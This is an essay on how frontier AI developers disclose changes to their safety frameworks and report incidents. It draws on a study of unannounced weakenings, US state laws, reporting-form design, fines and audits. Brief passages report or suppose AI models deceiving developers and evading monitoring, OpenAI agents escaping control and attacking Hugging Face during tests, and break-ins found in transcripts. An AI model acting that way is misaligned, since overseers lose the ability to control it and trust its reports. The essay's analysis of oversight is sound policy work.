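DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Version 2.0 set it at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and version 3.0 at progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The new wording drops the 2x example and the baseline years. It also drops the word "can", so a model that could cause such an acceleration no longer crosses the threshold until somebody has used it that way.

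Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the revision for DeepMind in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* and wrote that the company had "sharpened" its threshold definitions, although one of them had become vaguer. The post has several paragraphs on a new threshold for harmful manipulation and on the extension of DeepMind's safety reviews to large internal deployments.

OpenAI published a list of twelve changes with the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The first version promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. Under the second, OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". The list omits this change. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers at the time not to rely on the list because it was incomplete.

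Yet OpenAI's list includes several changes that a company trying to look good might have left out, such as giving safety drills a lower priority and handling the risks of persuasion outside the framework. Meta was blunter in 2026, stating in its changelog that the measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Anthropic has been inconsistent in disclosing similar changes to its safety policy. The policy had promised to pause scaling or delay release whenever safeguards fell behind. In 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's account. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and explained why at length, but it did not mention that it had also stopped promising to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger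 safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, notes that the policy also dropped radiological and nuclear risks and that the new text doesn't explain why.

These cases expose a gap in the study. The incident example at the start of this section had a severity for each incident, but Zhu gave every material change the same weight, so a lost promise to pause counts the same as a lost promise to keep a list. The results therefore can't show whether developers hid their worst changes. The rates for different kinds of commitment give little sign of it. Changes to what a company must do after a worrying test result went unannounced 53% of the time, compared with 78% for changes to internal governance, which most readers would probably find less alarming. (Zhu draws no conclusion from the differences between categories.)

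### Most of the silence has no direction

If developers had been as open about weakenings as they were about strengthenings, they would have failed to announce about 97 of the 187 weakenings instead of 130. The difference of 33 is about 13% of the 252 changes they did not fully announce. So even if self-interest caused the whole difference, self-interest in choosing which changes to mention would explain only a small part of the silence.

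The developers also did not publicize much of their good news. They did not fully announce 94 of 151 new commitments or the 28 strengthenings. xAI published no account of its revisions and announced none of its 23 strengthenings. A company that only wanted to look safe would have mentioned more of these changes.

That doesn't mean the other omissions are careless. A company may publish a short, general account because it expects a full list to contain more bad news than good, and the short account then omits the good news along with the bad. It may also think most readers don't want a list of 86 changes.

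The length of the accounts gives little support to the idea that their writers lacked time. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is more than 14,000 words long, but it fully announces only 28 of the 86 material changes. Listing all 86 at 20 words each would have taken 1,720 words, about an eighth of that length. Anthropic (2026) said its announcement would discuss "some of the thinking behind the changes", and the company evidently put its effort into giving reasons.

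Across the eight revisions, the strict rate tended to be lower where the developer had listed more items. The rank correlation was −0.58, where −1 would mean that the order of the revisions by silence was exactly the reverse of their order by number of items. For the number of words it was only −0.24. Eight revisions are too few to establish either relationship, and the correlation shrinks to −0.13 if one counts items per material change. But it is easy to see why a list would help more than an essay, since each new item usually covers another change, while another paragraph may only defend a change that the reader already knows about. (Zhu goes on to propose that the law should require such a list.)

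Software can also produce a redline in seconds. Anthropic's redline between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its policy marked all five material changes, while the accompanying version history and changelog fully announced only three. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions but not for version 3.0, the largest. It may have left that one out because the revision was embarrassing, or because a redline of a largely rewritten document marks so much text that few people would find it useful.

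### Innocent reasons for a one-sided account

Zhu finds that the pattern of omissions fits Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling, but does not infer that anyone meant to conceal anything. The people who write a changelog may simply list the changes they worked for. Someone who spent six months designing a new threshold for manipulation will remember to mention it, but there may be nobody who feels responsible for a "2x" that an editor deleted. Companies presumably have more staff who championed new safeguards than staff who championed removing old ones.

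Deletions are also harder to notice, because a writer summarising the new version of a framework has the additions in front of them but must check the old version to find what was removed. Zhu's figures support this only slightly, since developers failed to announce 74% of the commitments they removed and 68% of those they weakened but kept.

Motivated misreporting would also be one-sided. A company can announce a new safeguard in a sentence, but if it announces that it has weakened one, someone has to prepare answers to questions from journalists, regulators and the company's own employees. A tired writer might leave out the weakened safeguards to avoid that work, just as the survey respondents said "no" to avoid follow-up questions. The omissions would then make the company look better even though the writer didn't intend that.

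An account from inside Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell carelessness from self-interest. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, took significant responsibility for the policy's 2026 revision and defended it. He argued that policies requiring a lot of work for a modest gain in safety can divert safety staff from more important tasks and lead people to follow the letter of a rule instead of its spirit. He also wrote that the company's risk assessments had felt "subject to distortive pressures".

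Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required security so strong that Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it in time without something like a pause. The threshold therefore worked like a trigger question. A "no" would have spared Anthropic a great deal of work and protected a great deal of its business, so a false "no" would not have shown which motive mattered more. The Midas Project quotes Karnofsky as describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but adds that he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls because of it. He is hardly a neutral witness, since he worked for the company and led the revision. Most of the work he describes is building safeguards, which is a much larger burden than reporting on them.

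If Karnofsky is right about the pressure, weakening a commitment could make later reports more accurate, because a company has less reason to deny that a model is dangerous when admitting the danger no longer forces a pause. Williams and Freund also think the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that its models had reached higher thresholds.

### What would separate the causes

Zhu's study doesn't record how many people wrote each account, how long they had or what else they had to file, so it can't measure workload directly. The nearest substitute is whether a revision was completed before or after California's law took effect in January 2026. Developers failed to fully announce 60% of material changes in the three revisions completed before then, and 67% in the five completed afterwards. This suggests that a duty to justify changes hasn't yet made developers much more open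 about them. It is only weak evidence that heavier duties make companies less careful, because the difference is small and the two groups contain mostly different companies.

A regulator could do better by recording the staff hours spent on each filing and comparing them with whether the errors favor the developer. Suppose officials check a developer's filings against its internal records and find that each quarter's filings should have included 100 facts favorable to the company and 100 unfavorable ones. The omissions might follow one of these patterns.

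| Omissions in a quiet quarter | Omissions in a busy quarter | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bad, 10 good | 20 bad, 20 good | Workload |
| 20 bad, 5 good | 20 bad, 5 good | Self-interest |
| 20 bad, 5 good | 40 bad, 10 good | Both, or bad news that takes longer to report |

The last pattern would be the hardest to interpret. Officials could narrow down the explanations by comparing good and bad facts that take equally long to report, such as the number of safety tests a model passed and the number it failed. If busy staff still left out more failures than passes, the extra work of reporting bad news would be a poor explanation.

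Hours alone could mislead, because conscientious people may spend longer on a form, as they seem to have done in the Dutch business survey. Officials should also record how many other filings the same staff had due that month. Much of that number is set by filing deadlines, so it depends less than hours do on how careful the staff are.

Researchers could test the innocent explanations for one-sided changelogs without the companies' help, because Zhu has published the frameworks and the coding. They could give people with no stake in the matter the old and new versions of a framework and ask them to list the important changes, giving one group an hour and another a day. If both groups missed more weakenings than strengthenings, it would probably be because deletions are hard to notice. If only the one-hour group did, that would support the workload explanation. If even the one-hour group caught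 both kinds equally well, the companies' one-sided accounts would look more like a choice.

The companies' own drafts would be the best evidence that an omission was deliberate. If the first draft mentioned the lost "2x" and the published version did not, that would show that somebody had noticed the change and removed the mention of it. If no draft mentioned it, the writers more likely overlooked the change or never thought it worth including.

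## Forms that make the accurate answer easier to give

Officials will seldom see a company's drafts, but they write the questions it has to answer. A good form can spare staff pointless work and let them say when something hasn't been measured. This removes some innocent reasons for wrong answers, so the wrong answers that remain look more suspicious, although no form can make a dishonest company honest.

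Nobody has tested the designs below on AI developers. The evidence for them comes mostly from surveys, and for some designs there is very little.

### One filing for several offices

The simplest way to save work is to let a company report once. The Illinois and New York acts rule this out across states, because both impose their duties in addition to those under other laws.

Lawyers differ on how uniform the state laws are. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", whereas Davis Wright Tremaine think the shared template has effectively become a national standard. Both descriptions are fair, because the states share definitions but each collects its own reports.

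The offices could do some of the forwarding. New York's office may choose to pass incident reports to "other governmental entities". California's office may send them to the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", according to the statute as copied by the legal website Counsel Stack, and the Illinois wording is similar. New York could apparently forward a notice to California without a change in the law, but the developer would still have to file in California.

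The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, could supply a federal rule that all three states would accept in place of their own incident rules. In California, a developer would declare that it intends to follow the federal rule, and breaking that rule would then count as breaking state law. Incident reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to a summary from the office of Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) adds that state attorneys general could opt in to receive them too. The office of Jay Obernolte (2026), another sponsor, says the bill would create a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork. The bill was still pending in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

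For the imaginary incident of May 2028, replacing the four state notices with one federal report would cut the number of filings from eight to five. It would save almost no writing, because the same text already goes to all four state offices.

The bill could also create a mismatch with state law. It would treat a developer as large if it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The states require more than $500 million in revenue. The post says the bill would override state law only for three specific functions, so a company could be large under one set of rules and not under another. A Michigan bill has a third definition, which ignores computing power and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's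 *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Each new definition gives staff another question to settle before they can start on the report.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would give companies a single entry point for reporting cybersecurity and data-protection incidents. It would not merge European filings with American ones, which would require shared definitions, starting with the date of an incident. A common form could have separate boxes for the dates an incident started, ended and was discovered, and each office could use the dates it needs.

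However, a common form can be longer than each form it replaces. Suppose four offices each ask ten questions, and four of the ten are the same everywhere. Separate forms require 40 answers in total, and a combined form requires 28. That saves work for a company that reports to all four offices but nearly triples the number of questions for one that reports only to California. A wrong answer on the combined form would also reach every office, and the offices would have no separate answers to check it against.

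### A list of changes instead of a justification

Under all three state laws, a developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version with "a justification". A company can comply by justifying only the changes it wants to discuss. That may help explain why developers left so many changes unannounced in Zhu's study, although three of the eight revisions came before California's law took effect.

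A better rule would require companies to list every changed commitment, with the old text, the new text and whether the commitment became stronger or weaker. Omitting a weakened commitment from that list would break the rule, and a reader with both versions could prove it, whereas omitting it from an essay probably breaks no rule.

The evidence for lists is thin because it comes from only the eight revisions in Zhu's study. The stronger argument for lists is that they take little time to write. At five minutes per change, a list of 86 changes would take about seven hours, while a company may spend months revising its framework.

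A regulator could require a redline instead, which would take no judgement and almost no work. Critics usually object, with good reason, that a redline can bury what matters. In a heavily rewritten framework, a reader could easily miss a single deleted word, such as the "can" that Google DeepMind dropped from a threshold. A company that wanted to hide a change could reorder the chapters first. A redline of one document also won't show whether a deleted promise was moved to another document or dropped altogether.

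The list and the redline work best together, because readers can read the list and check it against the redline. The list should begin with the commitments that the company removed or weakened, since readers can also overlook these among 86 rows in the order of the document. Companies and their critics will sometimes disagree about whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment. The form should offer the label "both" for cases such as a developer testing its models more often but with easier tests.

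New York may not need a new law to require this, because its office can write regulations and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help transparency. The FRONTIER Act would help establish a shared definition of which framework changes are material. According to a summary from Lori Trahan's office, the under secretary would have 180 days to make rules on this.

### Trigger questions first

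In most of the experiments, people said "yes" more often when all the trigger questions came before any follow-up questions. This order might also work inside a developer, though it won't fool the developer's lawyers. An engineer who notices something odd could answer five short questions on an internal form and hand the case to a colleague for all the follow-up work, so the engineer would have no extra work to avoid by saying "no". The colleague might still want to close the case, so the company should keep the engineer's original answers.

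Asking for facts instead of legal conclusions would also help. "Did a critical safety incident occur?" is hard to answer when a model has deceived its developer. An engineer can usually tell from the records whether the model got around monitoring and whether this happened outside a test. The last part of the states' definition, whether catastrophic risk is materially greater, requires judgement, and if the developer decides it is not, nobody reports the event.

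A form could require the company to log every event that meets the factual parts, then give its judgement on the last part with a sentence of explanation. A "no" would leave a record that an official could check. It would also take some effort, which would narrow the difference in work between answering "no" and answering "yes". But if monitors flag hundreds of minor deceptions a quarter, staff may start pasting the same sentence into every row, and officials may stop reading the explanations.

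Grouping trigger questions is a good idea only if the follow-up questions are short, because survey respondents tended to skip details once their answers had committed them to follow-ups.

### Explanations can backfire

Adding an explanation to a difficult question made things worse in a 2019 test on an online version of the German job vacancy survey, reported in *More Clarification, Less Item Nonresponse in Establishment Surveys?* (Küfner, Sakshaug and Zins, 2021). Guides to questionnaire design recommend adding such explanations.

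The survey included questions about three dates connected with each firm's most recent hire, which too many firms had been leaving blank. The researchers randomly split the 1,683 eligible firms almost equally between the usual short questions and the same questions with two examples each, in italics just above the answer box. For the question about when the firm had started searching, the examples were the date it published the job advertisement and the "date of public posting". A fourth question, on when the job began, had no examples in either version.

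| Date requested | Left blank, short version | Left blank, version with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest possible start | 12.4% | 15.3% |
| Start of the search | 15.0% | 19.0% |
| Decision to hire | 13.6% | 19.9% |
| Start of the job (no examples) | 9.2% | 14.1% |

The difference for the earliest start was statistically weak, but the other three were clear. Firms evidently read the examples, because the average time they spent on the first question rose from 30 to 56 seconds. They also gave more impossible answers. The share of firms that put at least one search or hiring date in the future, for somebody they had already hired, was 3.3 percentage points higher with the examples.

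Küfner and colleagues offer several explanations. The extra text may simply have been more work. The examples may have suggested that precision mattered, so firms unsure of a date left it out. Or the examples may have been confusing. A firm that advertised a job on its own website on Monday and on a job board on Thursday had two suitable dates and no rule for choosing between them, and a firm that hired someone who applied unprompted had no suitable date.

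If unsure firms had merely stopped guessing, the remaining answers would have been more accurate. The increase in impossible dates counts against this explanation, but the researchers had no records to check the plausible dates against.

The results of Küfner and colleagues' German experiment may not apply to AI developers, whose lawyers are used to long definitions, because nearly two thirds of the firms studied had fewer than ten employees. The experiment also tested examples, and a fixed rule might have worked better. For instance, the question "When did the first advertisement appear?" has one answer for any firm that advertised. An incident form that asked developers to "Give the date of the incident, for example when the model evaded monitoring or when staff discovered it" would repeat the mistake made in the German experiment. Separate boxes for the two dates would avoid it. Küfner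 and colleagues' best advice is to experiment before changing a real form, since without a comparison group nobody would have known that the examples did harm.

### How exact, and "not measured"

The German form accepted only an exact date and had no box for "don't know". A manager who remembered only that the search had begun in March had to invent a day, which could be wrong, or leave the question blank and omit the month too.

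A form can avoid this by stating how exact an answer must be. Suppose a developer estimates its training compute at 1.08 × 10^26 operations, but the estimate could be off by 10%, enough to put the model below the American threshold of 10^26. If the form has only one box, the company could report a convenient 0.99 × 10^26, which would be hard to fault. If the form requires a range, an official can see that the company might be covered, and can ask for the logs.

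For some facts, a company has no range to give, so the form needs a "not measured" box that means only that. A blank space for failed safety tests could mean that the company ran no tests, ran them and found no failures, found failures and withheld them, or thought the question didn't apply. Only the first of these is "not measured". A company that reports a count of incidents should also give the number of transcripts it searched, because "none" is reassuring only with that number.

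"Not measured" is also the easiest answer to give. Tired staff could tick it when two phone calls would get them the figure, and a company with something to hide could tick it every quarter. A regulator could add a single follow-up question asking whether the company gives this figure to its board, its investors or any other authority. A company that falsely answered "no" would be telling a specific lie, which is riskier than leaving a vague gap. Adding several follow-ups would be a mistake, because staff would soon learn that inventing a number is quicker.

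Küfner and colleagues mention an earlier web survey of businesses in which prompting people for an answer reduced blanks. An online form for AI developers could also prompt anyone who tries to skip a question, as long as "not measured" is one of the options. Otherwise, people may guess.

### Fields that fill themselves

Software can use automatic logs to fill in much of a report, such as when a training run ended or when monitoring went offline, which saves typing and avoids typos. In the Dutch business survey, one headcount figure became more consistent when software did the addition. Illinois has taken a small step in this direction by requiring machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims".

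But logs record only what somebody set them up to record, and an error in them will reach every form that draws on them.

Filling fields from the previous report is riskier, because people tend to accept what is already on the page, as the German survey respondents did when they confirmed false information about their own benefits. Suppose five facts in a quarterly risk summary go out of date each quarter, and reviewers catch a share r of all outdated facts each time they check. The number they miss each quarter settles at 5(1 − r)/r.

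| Share of outdated facts caught each quarter | Outdated facts left in the summary, in the long run |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 20 |

So the harm from old answers ranges from small to large depending on how alert reviewers are. The calculation assumes that an old error is as easy to spot as a new one, but people probably stop noticing a sentence they have approved three times, so the real figures are probably worse.

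The Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours light regulation, worries that California's quarterly summaries will become "bureaucratic sludge" because they are due even when nothing has changed. A "no change" box would remove most of that text, but it would also make it easy to stop checking. A safer form would show the previous answer and require staff to enter the date someone last verified it and the record they used. For facts that change often, the form should leave the answer blank, to be filled in only from current logs.

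### Why a dozen companies can't share out the questions

Statistical agencies also shorten long forms by using split questionnaires, in which each person answers a short core of questions and a random selection of the remaining modules. GESIS's *Split Questionnaire Designs as a clever way to make surveys shorter* (2025) explains how researchers then estimate the missing answers from related ones. For example, people who worry about climate change tend to support environmental policies, so an answer about one helps predict the other. This works best if the two questions are in different modules, because then many people who aren't asked one still answer the other.

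In a simulation GESIS describes, which used data from a German internet panel, estimates were most accurate when the researchers spread questions over modules at random. Estimates were worse when the researchers kept each topic together, although adding the most informative questions to the core helped. The simulation examined the statistical estimates and, unlike Peytchev and Peytcheva's experiment, did not test whether people made fewer errors on shorter forms.

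The method suits surveys of thousands of businesses. If 12,000 firms each get one of four modules, 3,000 answer each one, and the agency can estimate a share of 20% to within about 1.4 percentage points. With 12 AI developers, only three would answer each module, and the regulator would have to estimate the other nine companies' answers from those three. That would not work, because a regulator needs to know whether a particular company's monitoring failed, which an average can't show.

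Developers could answer a form's modules in rotation. Suppose the full form has a core of 10 questions and four modules of 15. Answering all of it every quarter takes 280 answers a year. Answering the core and one module each quarter takes 100, and the regulator still gets every module once a year. Questions about incidents and framework changes belong in the core because they can't wait. The regulator should choose the order at random and announce each module shortly before it is due, or companies may tidy up only the records they know will be covered. But short notice means more rushed answers, and some answers will be nearly a year old before the company has to update them.

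### A question rewritten

The following question is an illustration and does not come from any regulator's form.

> Describe and justify in detail every material modification to the framework. For each one, state what changed, why, how you expect it to affect the assessment, mitigation and governance of catastrophic risk, what evidence you relied on, which models it affects and when you decided on it. If there were none, say so.

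This single question requires eight answers for each change: nature, purpose, three kinds of effect, evidence, models and date. Suppose the imaginary developer's revision of 2 May 2028 changed the substance of nine passages and only the wording of three others. An honest reply would contain 72 answers, eight for each substantive change, while a company that decides nothing was material can reply in one sentence.

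In the rewritten version, software compares the two frameworks and creates a row for each altered passage. Staff first label all 12 rows, then answer three short questions about each row not labelled "wording only". The form has one sentence of explanation: a commitment is weaker if the company may now do something the old text ruled out, or skip something it required. The row for the biological threshold might look like this.

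| Field | Filled in by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Date of approval (once per revision) | Software | 2 May 2028 |
| Old text | Software | Extra safeguards apply from a score of 60% on the biology test |
| New text | Software | Extra safeguards apply from a score of 75% on the biology test |
| Stronger, weaker, both, new, removed, moved or wording only | Staff | Weaker |
| Reason, in one sentence | Staff | Two models scored above 60% but failed harder trials |
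| Evidence, or "none" | Staff | Report on the trials, attached |
| Released models affected, "none" or "not yet determined" | Staff | The model of 3 April, which scored 68% |

The last entry is the most useful because it shows that a model already in use has just lost its extra safeguards, which a general justification could easily have left out. The company could publish the same table for all three states and send it to the EU's AI Office as the changelog.

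| | Original question | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that staff write or choose | 72 | 39 |
| Fields that software fills and staff check | 0 | 25 |
| Answers if staff decide that nothing was material | 1 | 12 |

The total number of boxes falls only from 72 to 64, but staff have to produce little more than half as many answers themselves, and most are a single word or sentence. Staff also have less to gain from evasion. Deciding that nothing was material saved 71 answers under the original question and saves 27 under the rewritten one.

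Staff answer the same three questions about every substantive change, whether they mark it "stronger", "weaker" or "both". Weakened commitments matter most, but if only they required evidence, staff would have a reason to choose "both" or "stronger" instead.

A regulator could test both versions on frameworks that companies have already published. Two groups of volunteers would describe the same revision, one with each version, and the regulator would compare how many weakened commitments each group correctly identified. The rewritten version would probably produce more complete answers, because software finds the passages. It is less certain that people would label those passages more accurately.

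Staff could still label the new biology threshold "wording only". Any reader would see from the two numbers that the label was false, but a form cannot make the company correct it.

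## Checks and penalties that make false answers costly

A company that has labelled a weakened safeguard "wording only" will correct the label if the lie costs more than the admission. Economists have treated lawbreaking this way since Gary Becker applied the idea to crime in 1968. If p is the chance that somebody detects a false answer, F is the penalty and s is what the falsehood saves, a false answer does not pay when

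p × F > s

If a false answer has a 5% chance of being detected and the fine is $1 million, the expected fine is $50,000. That deters only false answers that save the company less than $50,000.

### What the laws can charge

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The fine applies to missing documents, unreported incidents, a large developer's failure to follow its own framework, and materially false or misleading statements. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's ban on materially false or misleading statements extends to the confidential risk summaries and incident reports, according to Pao, Brien and Quinn's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026).

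The EU can impose far larger fines. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving a misleading answer to a Commission request for information. The table gives the largest saving that each maximum fine would deter.

| Chance of detection | California, or a first violation in New York | Later violation in New York | EU, for a company with turnover of €10 billion |
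|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $150,000 | €15 million |
| 25% | $250,000 | $750,000 | €75 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $3 million | €300 million |

California's fine is at most $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in that much about every 18 hours. If an honest answer would delay a launch and cost the company $10 million, the fine could not deter a lie even if detection were certain.

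The same fine is large compared with the cost of being careful. If finding a figure takes 20 hours of staff time at $200 an hour, guessing saves $4,000, far less than an expected fine of $50,000. So the state fines are high enough to make carelessness unprofitable for the company, but too low to stop its most valuable lies. However, the employee who guesses does not pay the fine and may never have heard of it. If nobody can measure the fact, a larger fine only gives the company a reason to be vague.

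Duplicate filings help a little to deter false statements. A company that sends the same false statement to California and New York risks two fines, so a 5% chance of detection would deter it from lying to save up to $100,000, twice as much as with one fine.

### Who would notice a false answer

The American laws are weak at detecting false answers. Under SB 53, California can investigate a company it suspects, but nobody routinely checks the others. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering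 government to verify their claims, but it also calls for California to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI.

In California's largest case so far, the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

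OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks, according to Attorney General Rob Bonta's account in The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). An incident inside a company's own systems has no victim to report it, so it is presumably much less likely to be detected.

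The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Unfair competition carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation, but courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received a misleading statement. Counted that way, a statement received by 400 people would be enough to reach SB 53's maximum of $1 million. Bonta says his office is monitoring compliance with SB 53, but no fine under that law is publicly known.

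An older case shows that a mandatory report can expose a misleading public statement. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then part of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Pao and colleagues recount that Cruise publicly suggested the car had stopped on impact, but had to tell regulators what had happened. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a court let key claims proceed after comparing the two versions.

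The court also held that Cruise could be liable for claiming "Level 4" autonomy, which has a technical definition, but not for calling its cars "fully driverless". Pao and colleagues, lawyers at Cooley, therefore advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public statements, which courts are less likely to measure against a definition. This is sound legal advice, but it will make public statements less informative. A regulator that raises its fines for false statements should also require answers specific enough to be proven false.

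### Outside auditors

An auditor with access to a company's records could raise the chance of detecting a false answer without waiting for a victim or a leak to expose it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice in AI. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, so the audits now available can catch some lies but can't rule out others.

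The access auditors need depends on the question. The paper lists the internal workings of models, training processes, records of how the company used its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors could work on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise documents that the auditors never see. But if the developer supplies that system, the auditors are relying on the company again.

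Who pays the auditor matters at least as much, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one. The paper calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, though several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from a larger market for audits. An experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the worry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors chosen and paid by the factories systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted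 less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the payments. Smoke is also easier for an auditor to remeasure than the risk of a catastrophe. Still, the researchers checked whether the reports were true.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends a public body to oversee the auditors and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. The pool of experts is small. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

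### California's attempts to require audits

In 2024, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a yearly outside audit and given the Attorney General access to the unredacted report, but the governor vetoed it. An early version of SB 53 required audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement to answer the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

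The state has since begun to prepare for audits without requiring them. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports new laws that create a state registry of auditors and provide for independent organisations to assess AI systems.

The Assure Act, introduced on 7 December 2026, would go much further. It would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend California's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models, as Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. In an emergency, state officials could also stop a company from training a model, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal. A bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, apparently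 the same one, would require outside evaluators to oversee development continuously, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026).

Auditors who are always on site could notice an unreported incident that a yearly visitor might miss. But they might come to see problems the way the staff do. The news reports don't say who would choose or pay them.

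### Checking ten facts or all of them

Audits also add to the staff's workload. A separate California bill, from state senator Josh Becker, would add monthly reports on computing power and have independent evaluators verify them. The San Francisco Focal says the cost of the evaluators is still undecided.

Checking a random sample of the facts in a report takes less time than checking all of them. Suppose a report contains 100 facts, each check takes the company three hours, and a checker always recognises a false answer.

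| Facts checked | Chance of catching a single false fact | Chance of catching at least one of five | Company's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 30 hours |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 60 hours |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 300 hours |

If staff have been careless throughout, a small sample will probably include an error. But a company that tells one deliberate lie has a 90% chance of passing a check of ten facts. With a fine of $1 million, the expected penalty is $100,000, so the check deters only lies that save the company less than that. A regulator could cheaply improve the odds of catching such a lie by always checking the few answers that a company would most like to falsify, such as the number of failed safety tests, and choosing the rest at random.

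The possibility of a check can change behaviour, at least among taxpayers. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom the tax authority audited at random. Earlier audits and letters threatening a new one led people to declare more of the income that only they reported. Neither affected income that employers or banks reported separately, because people hardly ever hid it. A cloud company could similarly report how much computing power an AI developer had rented, but this would not work for developers that own their chips.

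Random checks that start from the company's report can't find an incident that the company left out. Sampling the company's transcripts would not help much either. Anthropic found four serious break-ins among about 481 million transcripts, so a random million would have had less than a 1% chance of including even one. Starting with the monitoring system's alerts and with interviews would work better, but it would take an auditor longer. A regulator could check ten facts every quarter and pay for a full audit every few years, or whenever the small checks found something bad.

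### A signature

If a regulator requires a named officer to certify each report, that officer can be punished for a false answer, as well as the company. Since 2002, American law has required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, and one who willfully certifies a false report risks up to 20 years in prison. That risk may deter an executive who would be willing to risk $1 million of the shareholders' money.

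Certification also creates paperwork, because a sensible officer will ask every department head to sign a similar statement before signing the main one. The officer can't vouch for a fact that nobody measured, so the main statement should say which records the officer relied on and which answers are estimates.

For some years regulators had reason to think that the position of the signature mattered too. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* that people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in rather than after. Their evidence included an experiment with customers of a car insurer, who had a reason to understate how far they drove. Those who signed first reported driving about 10% more. Government agencies adopted the idea, which cost almost nothing.

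The finding didn't hold up. In 2020 the original researchers and two colleagues published *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, which reported no effect in six new experiments with more than 5,000 people. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had almost certainly fabricated the insurer's data. The distances were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 miles, with none higher, whereas real drivers' distances cluster around typical values. The journal retracted the original study that year.

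A regulator can put the signature wherever is convenient. Legal liability is what might make an officer careful, and it works only if somebody may check the report.

### Crying wolf

A heavy fine for failing to report can lead to too many reports. Takáts (2011) modelled this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, using the rules that require banks to report suspected money laundering. In the model, a bank monitors payments at some cost and sees only imperfect signs of crime. If it fails to report a payment that later proves criminal, it pays a fine. As the fine grows, the bank reports less suspicious payments. If it ends up reporting everything, investigators can't use its reports to decide which payments to examine.

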